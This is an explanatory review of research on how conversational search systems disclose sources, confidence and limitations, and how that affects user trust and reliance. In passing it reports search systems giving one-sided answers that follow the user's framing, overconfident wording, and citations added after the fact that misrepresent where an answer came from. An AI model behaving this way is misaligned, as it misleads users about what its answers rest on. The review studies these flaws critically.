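# Disclosure of sources, confidence and limitations in conversational search, and its effect on user reliance

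## What a search answer can disclose, and how its effect on reliance is measured

A conversational search system answers a query in generated prose, usually from web pages it has retrieved, and may take follow-up questions. Examples include Perplexity, ChatGPT with web search, and the AI Overviews that Google shows above or among its results. These systems process the pages and return a few sentences, whereas a conventional search engine returns a list of pages for the user to read.

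This saves the user time, but it also removes most of the cues people relied on to decide whether to believe something they found online. Designers can restore some of those cues by showing where an answer came from, how likely it is to be right, or what might be wrong with it. *Disclosure* means anything a system shows so that users can judge an answer. It is hard to tell whether disclosure works, because a notice or a link can change how much people trust a system without making them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

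### From query to answer

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and a language model uses the results to answer the question. Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, describe this process as retrieving passages, picking out "information nuggets" (the small pieces of text that bear on the question) and combining them into a short reply. In the fuller design they envision, the system also returns a confidence score and looks for flaws in its reply, which ordinary RAG does not do.

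Conversational search often looks for more than the user typed. Google's guidance for website owners describes "query fan-out", in which the model runs several related searches at once. A question about fixing a lawn full of weeds might also trigger searches for the best herbicides, chemical-free ways to remove weeds and ways to prevent them. The answer may therefore rest on pages that a search for the user's words would not have found.

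### What a list of links showed

*Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic results page as a list of about ten entries, each with a title, a short extract, a web address and often a date or an author. A reader could see who had published each page, roughly how old it was, and whether the other entries seemed to agree, without opening any of them.

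*Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) gives two examples of what users lose when a single answer replaces a list of results. In the first, a tenant asks who can help them avoid eviction. The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. A results page shows this mixture, whereas a generated answer might blend several of the pages and link to only one. In the second, someone in the United States wants the phone number of a 24-hour advice nurse and does not know that the right number depends on their hospital or insurer. The web addresses in a results list would name several health-care organisations, giving the user a chance of noticing this. An answer containing a single number could be genuine and still give the user no sign that there was a choice to make.

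Lists of search results have flaws too. Shah and Bender point out that a results page full of stereotypes can look like a neutral report on the world, and that people spreading misinformation learned to get their pages placed beside credible ones. Zamani and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which searchers preferred longer extracts and found them more informative, but the extra text did not always help them identify the relevant documents.

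### Sources

A *citation* is a link or reference attached to an answer, or to a claim in it, as its source. *Attribution* is broader and means identifying whose content an answer draws on and giving a way to reach it. RAG does neither by default. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) explain in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that the model receives the documents, but developers must add a mechanism that links its sentences to them.

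Of the surveyed methods that draw on outside documents, 58% retrieve first and then write, 18% write first and then look for evidence, and 4% decide while writing when to search. The rest use documents supplied by the user. In-line citations, placed directly after the claims they support, appear in 62% of the studies and let a reader check an answer claim by claim. Few people will search a long report for the relevant line, but about 43% of the studies cite whole documents. Another 40% cite paragraphs, and only 12% cite individual sentences.

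It also matters when a system adds its citations. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with adding citations to a finished draft. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but supplied only 27% of the citations that a complete answer should have had. Adding them afterwards scored about 75% on both measures. But on ALCE, a question-answering benchmark, the more elaborate of the after-the-fact methods scored higher on both measures. Nearly all of the tests used a small model with 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Any developer may still have to choose between a few reliable citations and a fuller but less reliable set.

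A citation can support a claim and still mislead readers about where the claim came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the cited page supports the sentence and *faithful* if the model relied on that page. A citation can be correct but unfaithful when the model already learned the answer in training. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) explains that the model can write that answer first, then look through the retrieved passages and cite one that fits. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful. The 2026 paper repeats that experiment with a control that the original lacked, so the 57% is better taken as a sign that the problem exists than as a measure of how common it is.

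Readers who only want to know whether a statement is true need a page that supports it, whether or not the system used that page to write the answer. The distinction matters more to writers whose work shaped the answer but who get no link, and to readers who take a link as proof that the system looked the answer up. An older version of Google's guidance said that its models identify additional supporting pages while a response is being generated, which leaves it unclear which links informed the text and which only accompany it.

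### Confidence

A *confidence display* is a number, bar, colour or phrase that tells the user how likely the system takes its answer to be correct. A *hedge* is wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but". Behind either there should be an estimate, and developers have a few common ways of getting one:

- A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, and software can combine these into a score for the whole answer.
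- Software can put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree.
- The developer can simply have the model state how sure it is.

Word probability, agreement between repeated answers and a model's stated confidence are all indirect measures of accuracy. A low word probability may only mean that the same fact could be phrased in several ways. Repeated answers can all contain the same mistake. A model's stated confidence is also generated text, and it may not match how often the model is right. A system is *calibrated* when its confidence estimates match its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

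Search complicates confidence estimation because a model can have high confidence in what a page says even when the page is wrong. The retrieved passages also differ in how much of the question they answer. *Grounded and Transparent Response Generation for Conversational Information-Seeking Systems* (Łajewska, 2024) lists as an open problem how a system could state its confidence in individual snippets without knowing what a complete answer would contain. User studies can avoid these problems by assuming that a working confidence estimator exists and studying how people react to what it reports, as Łajewska and colleagues do.

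### Limitations

A *disclaimer* is a general warning that the system can be wrong. It is the same for every answer and takes no effort to produce. A *limitation notice* describes a problem with a particular answer, such as covering only one side of a dispute or relying on an old source. The system has to detect the problem before it can report it.

To detect questions that the retrieved pages cannot answer, Łajewska proposes a classifier that judges whether each sentence contains the answer. The software combines those judgements for each passage, then across all the top-ranked passages. Łajewska leaves slanted questions, opinionated sources and missing viewpoints for later work. Incompleteness may be the hardest problem to detect, since a system has no record of what it failed to find.

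### Where the demand for disclosure comes from

The idea that a search system should tell users about itself is older than today's chatbots. Radlinski and Craswell (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Conversational Search*, propose five properties that make a search system conversational: user and system can each take the initiative, the system remembers what came earlier, it can reason about sets of results as well as single ones, the user can make their need known, and the system makes itself known to the user. Azzopardi, Dubiel and colleagues (2018), in *A Conceptual Framework for Conversational Search and Recommendation*, explain the last property as showing what the system has understood, what actions it can perform and what options the user has. Zamani and colleagues, including Radlinski, describe it as revealing the system's capabilities and its corpus, the collection it searches.

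This is mostly disclosure about the system in general. It helps people form sensible expectations, which is useful in a chat window with no menu, but it does not tell them whether a particular answer is good. Łajewska and colleagues draw this distinction and argue that a system that gives users only a short text must itself report the flaws in that text.

Shah and Bender were responding to proposals from Google in 2021 for search systems that would answer questions the way an expert does. They thought this a poor goal and preferred tools that help people explore a range of sources. But they expected companies to build such systems anyway, so they listed what the systems should disclose, including their limitations, the nature of the source collection and training data, the economic forces that shape results, the potential to amplify social biases, and what users can do when they find an example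 of such bias. In the longer term, they wanted search systems to display sources prominently and keep snippets of text in their context.

Their argument relied partly on a low estimate of what language models could do, which has aged badly. Their point about what a reader can see has held up better because it does not depend on the model being weak. A far more accurate system could still leave the tenant unaware that some of the organisations offering help were predatory.

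### Reasons for and against

The simplest reason for disclosure is that it lets people check the answer. Shah and Bender borrow an example in which someone taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, asks how many drinks they can have that evening. A confident wrong answer with no accessible way to verify it puts that person in immediate danger. A visible source gives them a chance to catch the error. Confidence displays and limitation notices could help with errors that readers tend to miss. In crowdsourced experiments that Łajewska reports, people found one-sided or biased answers easier to spot than factual errors or invalid sources. Łajewska concludes that source links alone are not enough.

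Authors also have a stake in source disclosure, because an answer built from an article can make a visit to the article unnecessary, and a link is then the main way back to the author. Google has objected to mandatory attribution in the United Kingdom. Disclosure may also affect what users expect of a system. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025) cites a 2016 study of voice assistants which found that poor transparency kept users from learning what the assistants could do, and that this contributed to low acceptance.

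Checking an answer takes effort, and people often decide that the stakes don't justify the time. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. The records do not show whether users opened a link or looked elsewhere, so the true rate of checking may be higher. Spoken answers take more effort to check because a listener cannot skim. Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva (2022), in *Conversational Agents Trust Calibration*, warn that reading out too much detail would overload people, and concede that an assistant that questions its user's choices may seem confrontational.

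Disclosure may also lower acceptance, since a company that labels its answers as doubtful risks losing users to one that doesn't. Dubiel and colleagues accept that people must trust these systems before they will adopt them, but argue that designers should sometimes reduce that trust, because people who trust a system too much stop monitoring it. This seems to conflict with the finding that too little transparency put people off voice assistants. Both could be true, since openness might drive some users away at first and keep others from giving up on the system later.

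The most serious objection to disclosure is that it can falsely reassure people. Biswas and Lin invent the example, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday," which sounds as if it has a source but gives the reader nothing to open. In their data, which run to October 2025, 31.9% of the chatbot answers invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33% contained a written-out web address. This gap probably exaggerates the problem for search products, since many of the conversations were not searches and the saved records may lack links that users saw on screen. The objection also applies to real links if seeing a citation reassures people who never open it. A good disclosure might justify extra effort and some lost users, but one that reassures people about wrong answers is worse than none. Telling which kind a disclosure is requires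 measuring what people do.

### Trust, reliance and a worked example

*Trust* is a user's attitude towards a system or an answer, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is what the user does with the answer, usually measured by whether their final decision follows it. The two can differ, as when someone distrusts a system but uses its answer anyway because checking would take ten minutes. *Overreliance* means accepting wrong answers, and *underreliance* means rejecting right ones. A user's trust is *calibrated* if it rises and falls with the system's accuracy.

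An invented example shows why these distinctions matter. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a user who rejects an answer looks elsewhere and finds the right one 70% of the time. With no disclosure, users accept 95% of all answers. A general warning cuts acceptance to 75% for both right and wrong answers. With a signal related to accuracy, users accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

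| Interface | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers rejected | Right answers found after rejecting | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 76 | 19 | 5 | 3.5 | 79.5 |
| General warning | 60 | 15 | 25 | 17.5 | 77.5 |
| Signal related to accuracy | 72 | 8 | 20 | 14 | 86 |

The warning reduces overreliance from 19 cases to 15 but raises underreliance from 4 to 20, leaving users slightly worse off than with no warning. The signal also makes users more sceptical overall, but it leaves them much better off. Lower trust therefore doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Total acceptance is 75% with the warning and 80% with the signal, so a study that reported only how often people followed the system would make the two interfaces look nearly alike.

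The general formula is short. If *R* is the share of right answers that users accept and *W* the share of wrong ones, then

correct decisions = 70 + 24*R* − 14*W*.

If a disclosure moves *R* and *W* to the same value *a*, users make 70 + 10*a* correct decisions. The 10 is the difference between the system's 80 right answers and the 70 that users would find by themselves, so making users suspicious of every answer reduces correct decisions here. If users could find the right answer by themselves 90% of the time, the same warning would raise correct decisions from 80.5 to 82.5. A general warning therefore makes sense when people have a more accurate alternative to the system, and the case for it weakens as systems improve.

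This arithmetic counts every mistake equally, although a wrong answer about opioids and alcohol is worse than a wrong answer about mattresses. It leaves out the time users spend on the 20 or 25 answers they reject. It also assumes that users do equally well on every question they look up, when the questions the system gets wrong are probably harder for people too. But it does show that researchers must at least give participants both right and wrong answers and report acceptance separately for each.

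## Sources, confidence and limitations shown together

Łajewska and colleagues present their 2024 experiment as the first user study in conversational search to cover sources, confidence and limitations together. They expected that people who could see all three would judge answers more objectively. The experiment included both good and flawed answers, but participants only rated them and never had to decide whether to act on one.

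People rated the answers most useful when they didn't disclose their sources, confidence or limitations. This suggests that transparency makes a system somewhat less appealing, but other studies of search systems and AI products have had mixed results on this question.

### How the experiment worked

The participants were crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. The researchers received 273 submissions and accepted 160, which gave them ten conditions with 16 people in each. Each person judged the answers to ten queries. The conditions differed in three ways:

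- The answer was good, or the researchers had planted a flaw in it.
- The explanation (their word for the source, confidence and limitation attached to the answer) was accurate, or they had deliberately made it wrong.
- The explanation appeared as text or as visual elements.

These choices combine into eight conditions. In the other two, people saw a good or a flawed answer with no explanation.

One query was about the reaction in the United States to Black Lives Matter. Participants saw a short answer. In the text version, additional sentences gave the source, the system's confidence and a limitation of the answer. The visual version showed the confidence as signal bars like a phone's, the source in an expandable element, and the limitation in a warning box.

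In a companion experiment, reported in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) showed crowd workers answers with planted flaws. One answer recommends Penedès in Catalonia to someone who wants to combine hiking with Malbec wine. It praises the region's Malbec and links to a page about wine tours there, but Penedès doesn't produce Malbec. The link matches the place and the activity, so a reader who only glances at it has no reason to be suspicious. Another answer, about President Nixon's legacy, mentions the creation of the Environmental Protection Agency but is almost entirely about Watergate.

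In this experiment, from September and October 2023, people spotted one-sided answers more easily than factual errors. Even a missing or invalid source did not lower their confidence in an answer. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers planted isolated errors that they considered easy to detect and rejected anyone who failed more than three of ten attention checks. They also avoided asking directly about the sources, because the question would have prompted people to click. If readers miss errors this obvious, it makes sense to try telling them about the problem directly.

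### What changed the ratings

In the experiment with all three disclosures, Łajewska and colleagues found that people rated flawed answers as less correct, but surprisingly, the flaws had no reliable effect on any other rating, including usefulness. Wrong explanations, by contrast, lowered most of the ratings. Text and visual explanations did not differ in usefulness.

People noticed something wrong with the flawed answers, which is mildly encouraging. They should also have found those answers less useful, but they didn't. They may have judged usefulness by whether an answer was readable and addressed the question, and a flawed answer can meet both criteria.

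The effect of wrong explanations is harder to interpret. Participants saw the source, confidence level and limitation together, so the ratings can't show which one they reacted to. A low confidence level might put people off whether or not it is warranted. Participants probably didn't identify the wrong explanations from the sources, since none of them commented that a source failed to support the answer. People can notice a problem without mentioning it, but the lack of such comments is consistent with the result of the companion experiment.

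If ratings depend more on the explanation than on the answer, developers who want higher ratings have more incentive to write convincing explanations than to correct the answers. This could also hurt a system that gives good answers but unreliable explanations, because people would give low ratings to answers they should accept.

None of these averages shows whether the explanations helped people tell good answers from flawed ones. That depends on whether the gap between the ratings of good and flawed answers widens when accurate explanations are present.

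Later accounts of the experiment are more favorable to disclosure than its ratings justify. In the abstract of a 2025 doctoral thesis, Łajewska describes this line of work as "demonstrating the importance of enhancing the response with additional information". *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* cites the experiment as evidence that explanations improved perceived usefulness but took some additional mental effort, although the usefulness ratings went in the other direction. The ratings give little support to the hypothesis the experiment set out to test, that explanations are important for critical assessment, though the hypothesis is still reasonable.

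### Effort, gain and other explanations

Łajewska and colleagues explain the usefulness result by suggesting that explanations take time and attention to read, and may not give people enough in return. This is plausible for crowd workers in particular. They were paid to rate answers and had no plans to use them, so they had little to lose by believing a wrong one, such as that Penedès makes Malbec. If this is the reason, the result might not carry over to people with something at stake.

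People did not find the visual version more useful than the text, even though signal bars take less reading than a sentence about confidence. This counts against the effort account, but not decisively, because people using the visual version also had to expand an element to see the source and work out what the unfamiliar bars meant.

People may have preferred answers without explanations for at least two other reasons. Half of the conditions with explanations used deliberately wrong ones, which would lower the average for explanations overall. People may also have disliked the content of the explanations. A warning that an answer covers only part of a topic makes the answer look worse, even if the warning is quick to read.

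Designers can reduce effort by shortening explanations or hiding the details until someone asks for them. They can't do much about unwelcome news without weakening the disclosure, and they shouldn't want to if the news is accurate. A study could test these two causes directly by giving people decisions with consequences, recording how long they spend on each explanation, and varying its length separately from how unfavourable it is.

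The experiment's small size limits all of these findings. With 16 people in each condition, a comparison between two single conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation of people's average ratings, which is very large for a change of interface. The comparison of text with visual explanations pools conditions, so it has 64 people on each side and could detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. Before the experiment, Łajewska had asked whether extra interface elements were justified when a system could say the same thing in plain language. The result suggests that the format doesn't make a very large difference, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for either format.

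The researchers also ran many statistical tests. When there is no real effect, about one test in twenty will still show one at the usual 5% threshold. The finding that wrong explanations lowered most ratings is therefore more convincing than any effect that appeared in only one rating.

### Showing how a system works

Crowd workers rating prepared answers are a long way from people searching for something. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* reports a smaller study in which 16 people used a working system, built on a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 with live results from Google. They had four tasks: finding a substitute in a recipe, exploring an art movement, choosing an email service and identifying a mushroom. They did each task with a different interface, and each interface added something to the one before:

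| Interface | What it added | Mean satisfaction (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Answer text only | 5.00 |
| Least transparent | A list of sources | 4.60 |
| Transparent | The search query that the system had written | 3.38 |
| Most transparent | A yes-or-no line on whether the answer was in the source documents | 4.33 |

The researchers conclude that transparency lowered satisfaction. The table supports this only loosely, since satisfaction rose again with the most transparent interface. The ratings also varied a lot for a sample of 16 people, with standard deviations between 1.4 and 2.4 points. The baseline and the most transparent interface differed by 0.67 points. In a rough calculation that treats the ratings as independent, that is about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

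Another problem is that everyone used the interfaces in the same order, from baseline to most transparent, because the researchers worried that features appearing and then disappearing would confuse people. Participants were therefore more tired, and had seen more of the system's mistakes, by the time they reached the more transparent interfaces. Several became more critical as the session went on, especially after a bad answer. The random order of the tasks controlled for differences in difficulty, but not for fatigue or accumulated disappointment.

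The interviews are more informative than the scores. The researchers wanted to learn about people's mental models, meaning how they think a system works. Most participants could say roughly what a language model is, but few could use this to explain why they had received a particular answer. Some described the system as a statistical model trained on text from the internet, then a few minutes later said that it searched a database.

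Participants liked the list of sources and often opened the links, but most did not realize from them that the system had searched the web. The three who did already had a fuller picture of how such systems work. Some of the others had used chatbots that invented links or added them after writing the answer, so they weren't sure what these links were for. Two people worked out that the system had searched online when they saw its query and its sources together. The researchers had hoped the queries would show that the system took earlier conversation into account, but people copied them into an ordinary search engine to continue the task there.

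So a disclosure that is obvious to its designer can mean little to someone who lacks the background to interpret it. This is probably a bigger problem for people with less education or less experience with chatbots than these participants. The researchers recruited them from their own network, and all of them regularly used chatbots to search. Of the 14 who gave their education, 13 had a master's degree and one had a doctorate.

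In at least one case, lower satisfaction was a sign that disclosure had worked. During the mushroom task, a participant opened a link, found that the page had nothing to do with mushrooms, and decided to check all the other sources, which gave them better protection against a bad answer. Users may give a low satisfaction score because they caught an error like this or because they find the extra text annoying, and the score alone doesn't show which. Another participant, P7, expected to trust the last interface more than the first, because the first was "completely a black box".

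In the mushroom task, one participant said a system that wouldn't answer had done "a spectacular job in like not killing me" but had not completed the task. The researchers suspect that referring people to an expert lowers satisfaction while raising trust, which they offer as a hypothesis for later work. If they are right, whether disclosure appears to make a system more or less acceptable will depend on whether the questionnaire measures satisfaction or trust.

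### What expert users wanted to see

People who know a subject can judge much better whether a disclosure is any good. In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) watched 21 people use the October 2024 versions of conversational search products. Most were doctoral students or researchers, and they asked questions from their own fields and about public debates, such as whether zoos should exist. Seven used Perplexity, seven Bing Copilot and seven YouChat, and everyone used Google for comparison. The participants thought aloud as they read, in sessions lasting 90 minutes.

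All 21 complained that answers lacked detail, and all 21 found citations to pages that did not support the sentence or that the answer had misread. Other complaints were nearly as common:

| Complaint | Participants (of 21) |
|---|---|
| One-sided answers to debate questions | 19 |
| Selective use of what a source contained | 19 |
| Too few sources | 19 |
| Claims with no citation | 18 |
| Overconfident language | 16 |
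| No explanation of why the system chose its sources | 15 |
| Extra work to verify answers | 14 |
| More sources listed than used | 13 |

Every expert found a bad citation, although none of the crowd workers had mentioned one. The experts knew their subjects and typically spent five to ten minutes on each question, and the researchers encouraged them to open links. Source disclosure works best under these conditions, but few people search this way at home. Even in this setting, participant P4 admitted that on seeing a citation "you assume it's a valid source".

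The complaint about extra work complicates the effort-and-gain account. In the crowdsourced experiment, explanations may have added effort by giving people more to read. Here, some of the effort came from missing information. When a sentence had no citation, or a citation pointed to a whole page, participants had to go to the website and compare it with the answer themselves. A link to the exact passage would save them work even though it adds to what's on the screen.

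Participants hovered over about two sources on average in the conversational products, compared with about 12 in Google, and opened about one, compared with 3.8. Venkit and colleagues see this as a narrower kind of inquiry and worry about its effect on critical thinking. Some of the difference comes from how the products are designed, though, since the three systems displayed only 4.3 sources on average, far fewer than a page of Google results. A person using Google also usually has to open a result to get a detailed answer.

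Within the conversational products, people opened an average of 0.48 sources when the question was worded in favour of their own opinion and 1.72 when it was worded against it. The systems tended to argue for whichever side the question implied, so people were checking the answers they were inclined to dispute, which are not necessarily the wrong ones. A wrong answer that agrees with the user therefore gets the least scrutiny.

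From these sessions, the researchers drew 16 design recommendations. Several concern the answer itself, such as giving balanced replies to leading questions. The ones about disclosure are more specific than "show sources":

- Show which part of a source contains the cited information, and which part of the answer it supports.
- Let people see details of a source by hovering over the citation.
- Identify the type of source, so that readers can tell a research article from a blog post, and give some reason for choosing it.
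- List only the sources that the answer uses.
- Mark the sentences that come from the model's training and not from a retrieved page, perhaps with a colour or a disclaimer.
- Say so when there isn't enough information to answer.

None of the 16 recommendations is to show a confidence score. For overconfident language, the researchers recommend supporting claims with objective details such as figures and percentages. Experts could check these details, but including them could easily make a wrong answer more persuasive to everyone else. The recommendations are requests drawn from interviews, and the researchers did not build an interface to test them. People often ask for features they later ignore, so the list is better evidence of what experts find lacking than of what would change their behaviour.

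### Whether disclosing quality puts people off

Ratings and complaints are weak evidence about adoption, since people risk nothing by giving them. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 330 participants made choices for money. It draws on the economic idea of a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. The experiment directly tests whether information about quality makes people use AI less, although it doesn't involve search.

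The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones, called lemons, 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, but a third of the lemons also had a high score. A final group, who faced nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the one good system with certainty.

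The value of the accuracy label follows from these numbers. With six lemons, four good systems and two lemons have high scores, so a person who picks a system with a high score has a 4 in 6 chance of getting a good one. The expected accuracy is (4/6 × 90%) + (2/6 × 15%) = 65%. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| Lemons among the ten systems | Expected accuracy, random choice | Expected accuracy, choice among high scores |
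|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

Erlei and colleagues assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time without help. On that assumption, the label should change behaviour most when there are six lemons, because delegating is then the better choice only with the label. With nine lemons, people should do the work themselves with or without the label.

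The label made no significant difference to how often people delegated, whatever the number of lemons. But people who saw it picked lemons less often when choosing a system, which gave them about 1.2 more correct decisions out of ten with three lemons and 0.8 more with six. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

The experiment found no significant difference in delegation, so it gives no sign that disclosure discourages it. But it can't exclude a fairly large effect in either direction, because with six lemons the estimate is compatible with the label cutting the odds of delegating by about half or raising them by about three quarters.

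Full disclosure raised adoption. Among people facing nine lemons, those with full information delegated 57.7% of their decisions, compared with about a third in the other two groups combined. They also made about three more correct decisions out of ten than people with no information. But they could have delegated everything to a system that was right 90% of the time, and by holding back they lost the equivalent of about five correct decisions out of 30. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. People can therefore rely too little on a good system even when they have full information about it.

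### How real the trade-off is

The evidence for a trade-off between transparency and acceptance is not strong. It comes mainly from the usefulness ratings of crowd workers who had no use for the answers, and the satisfaction scores of 16 people who always saw the most transparent interface last. There is also evidence against a trade-off: some participants welcomed source links, experts wanted far more disclosure than they got, and information about quality caused no detectable fall in use in one market. Disclosure is still quite likely to reduce immediate satisfaction slightly, because extra text takes effort to read and bad news is unpleasant.

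A disclosure that lowers satisfaction can still help people. If it exposes a wrong answer, they benefit, and a developer who removes it to restore their satisfaction makes them worse off. But a vague or mistaken warning that makes people less satisfied with a correct answer only harms them. Both effects lower the average satisfaction score equally, and neither the crowdsourced experiment nor the two studies of people using search systems measured the acceptance rates needed to distinguish them.

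The lemons experiment also offers only limited reassurance about the risk of losing users to a less open competitor, because all ten systems in a group disclosed the same kinds of information. People who saw a poor score moved to a better system, but they could not choose one that disclosed nothing. This resembles a market in which the law requires every company to disclose. These experiments did not test what happens when a search company voluntarily shows its doubts and a confident rival shows none.

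## Uncertainty expressed in words: an experiment with medical questions

Hedging is one of the easiest disclosures a search system can make, since it takes only a few words at the start of an answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether those words change people's decisions. Unlike the studies that collected ratings, this one recorded each participant's final decision both when the system's answer was right and when it was wrong, so it can distinguish lower trust from better judgement.

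People who saw first-person hedges accepted fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Some of the improvement probably depends on conditions in the experiment that ordinary searches lack.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited crowd workers in the United States in September 2023. They excluded 252 of the 656 responses for poor quality, which left 404 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people can't answer from memory and that a search engine doesn't answer directly. One was whether the US Food and Drug Administration has approved the drug spironolactone for treating acne. It hasn't, although doctors sometimes prescribe it for that. Participants could use any resource, including a search engine.

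The experiment had four groups:

- The *no AI* group saw only the questions.
- The *no hedge* group also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine.
- The *first-person hedge* group saw the same answers, but half of them began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like".
- The *impersonal hedge* group saw phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems like" on half of the answers.

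The answers were lightly edited responses that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. The researchers chose four right answers and four wrong ones, so the system's 50% accuracy in the experiment doesn't measure how good Copilot was. Because they placed the hedges at random, a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

Each hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" that otherwise opened the answer, and the rest of the text stayed the same. People who saw a hedge therefore also didn't see a direct "Yes" or "No", and this may account for part of the effect.

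### Agreement, accuracy and checking

| Measure | No AI | No hedge | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the system's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the system's answer (out of 5) | n/a | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 |
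| Reported doing their own internet search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

First-person hedges reduced people's agreement with the system and their confidence in its answers, and raised their accuracy by about nine points, compared with no hedge. Impersonal hedges changed all three measures in the same directions, but by amounts that could be due to chance. People's average confidence in their own final answers didn't differ reliably between the groups. But within both hedged groups, people were slightly less confident when the system had hedged than when it hadn't.

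People without the AI did best and were also faster. This comparison is unfair to AI search because the system was wrong half of the time, but it shows how much an AI answer can displace other research. Among people without the system, 93% reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw its unhedged answers.

Hedges didn't reliably increase the use of links. In the raw data, people opened a link for about a third of the answers in every group, but individuals varied widely. In the impersonal group, 50 of the 94 participants never opened a link, while 17 opened at least one for every question. Many more people said they had based an answer on the linked sources than had opened a link, perhaps because some judged a source by its title.

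### Right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues split only the final answers by whether the system was right, and they hadn't preregistered this analysis. They report accuracy, but their figures convert directly into acceptance rates because anyone who gets a yes-or-no question wrong after seeing a wrong answer must have agreed with it. For the no-AI group, the table shows how often people reached the system's answer on their own.

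| Group | Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | All | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| No hedge | All | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person hedge | All | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| | Without a hedge | about 92% | 56.4% |
| | With a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal hedge | All | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| | Without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| | With a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

In a comparison of whole groups, first-person hedges cut acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 52% and left acceptance of right answers about the same. Good disclosure should have this effect, but it is surprising here because the hedges were random and so gave no information about which answers were wrong. People must have got that information somewhere else.

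The most likely explanation is that hedges prompted some people to check the answer. In the first-person group, 34% reported doing their own search when the answer had a hedge, compared with 23% when it didn't. Searching tends to overturn wrong answers and confirm right ones, so it can reduce overreliance without causing much underreliance. In their written comments, 13 people said the system's uncertainty had led them to search, and 11 said it had led them to use the links.

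Overreliance persisted partly because most people still didn't search. Only half of the wrong answers carried a hedge, and one participant took the absence of a hedge as a sign that the system was probably right. Even with a first-person hedge, people accepted 48% of wrong answers. After its opening words, a hedged answer was as fluent and detailed as an unhedged one and had the same citations. About one person in ten reported not noticing the hedges.

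People who never saw the system gave the same wrong answers 35% of the time, so the unhedged system raised the error rate on these questions by about 32 percentage points. First-person hedges removed a little under half of that increase.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges had the stronger effect. The group averages support this, but a direct comparison of the two hedged groups found no reliable difference in agreement or accuracy. On individual answers, the impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than the first-person hedge did, by 15 points compared with 8.

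The group averages differ mainly because of the unhedged answers. People in the first-person group accepted 56% of unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges. Their suspicion of the hedged answers seems to have carried over to the others.

The participants' explanations of the hedges suggest why. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to limitations of the system, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. People have more reason to doubt a system's other answers if they attribute its uncertainty to the system than if they attribute it to a hard question. This explanation is a guess based on small groups, and the difference on unhedged answers could also be due to chance.

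The same spread of suspicion could make developers reluctant to use first-person hedges. People who saw them rated their willingness to depend on the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges and 3.36 for those who saw impersonal ones. Their ratings of its competence and honesty didn't reliably change. This is some evidence for the trade-off between disclosure and adoption, although the system hedged half of its answers, which a commercial product is unlikely to do.

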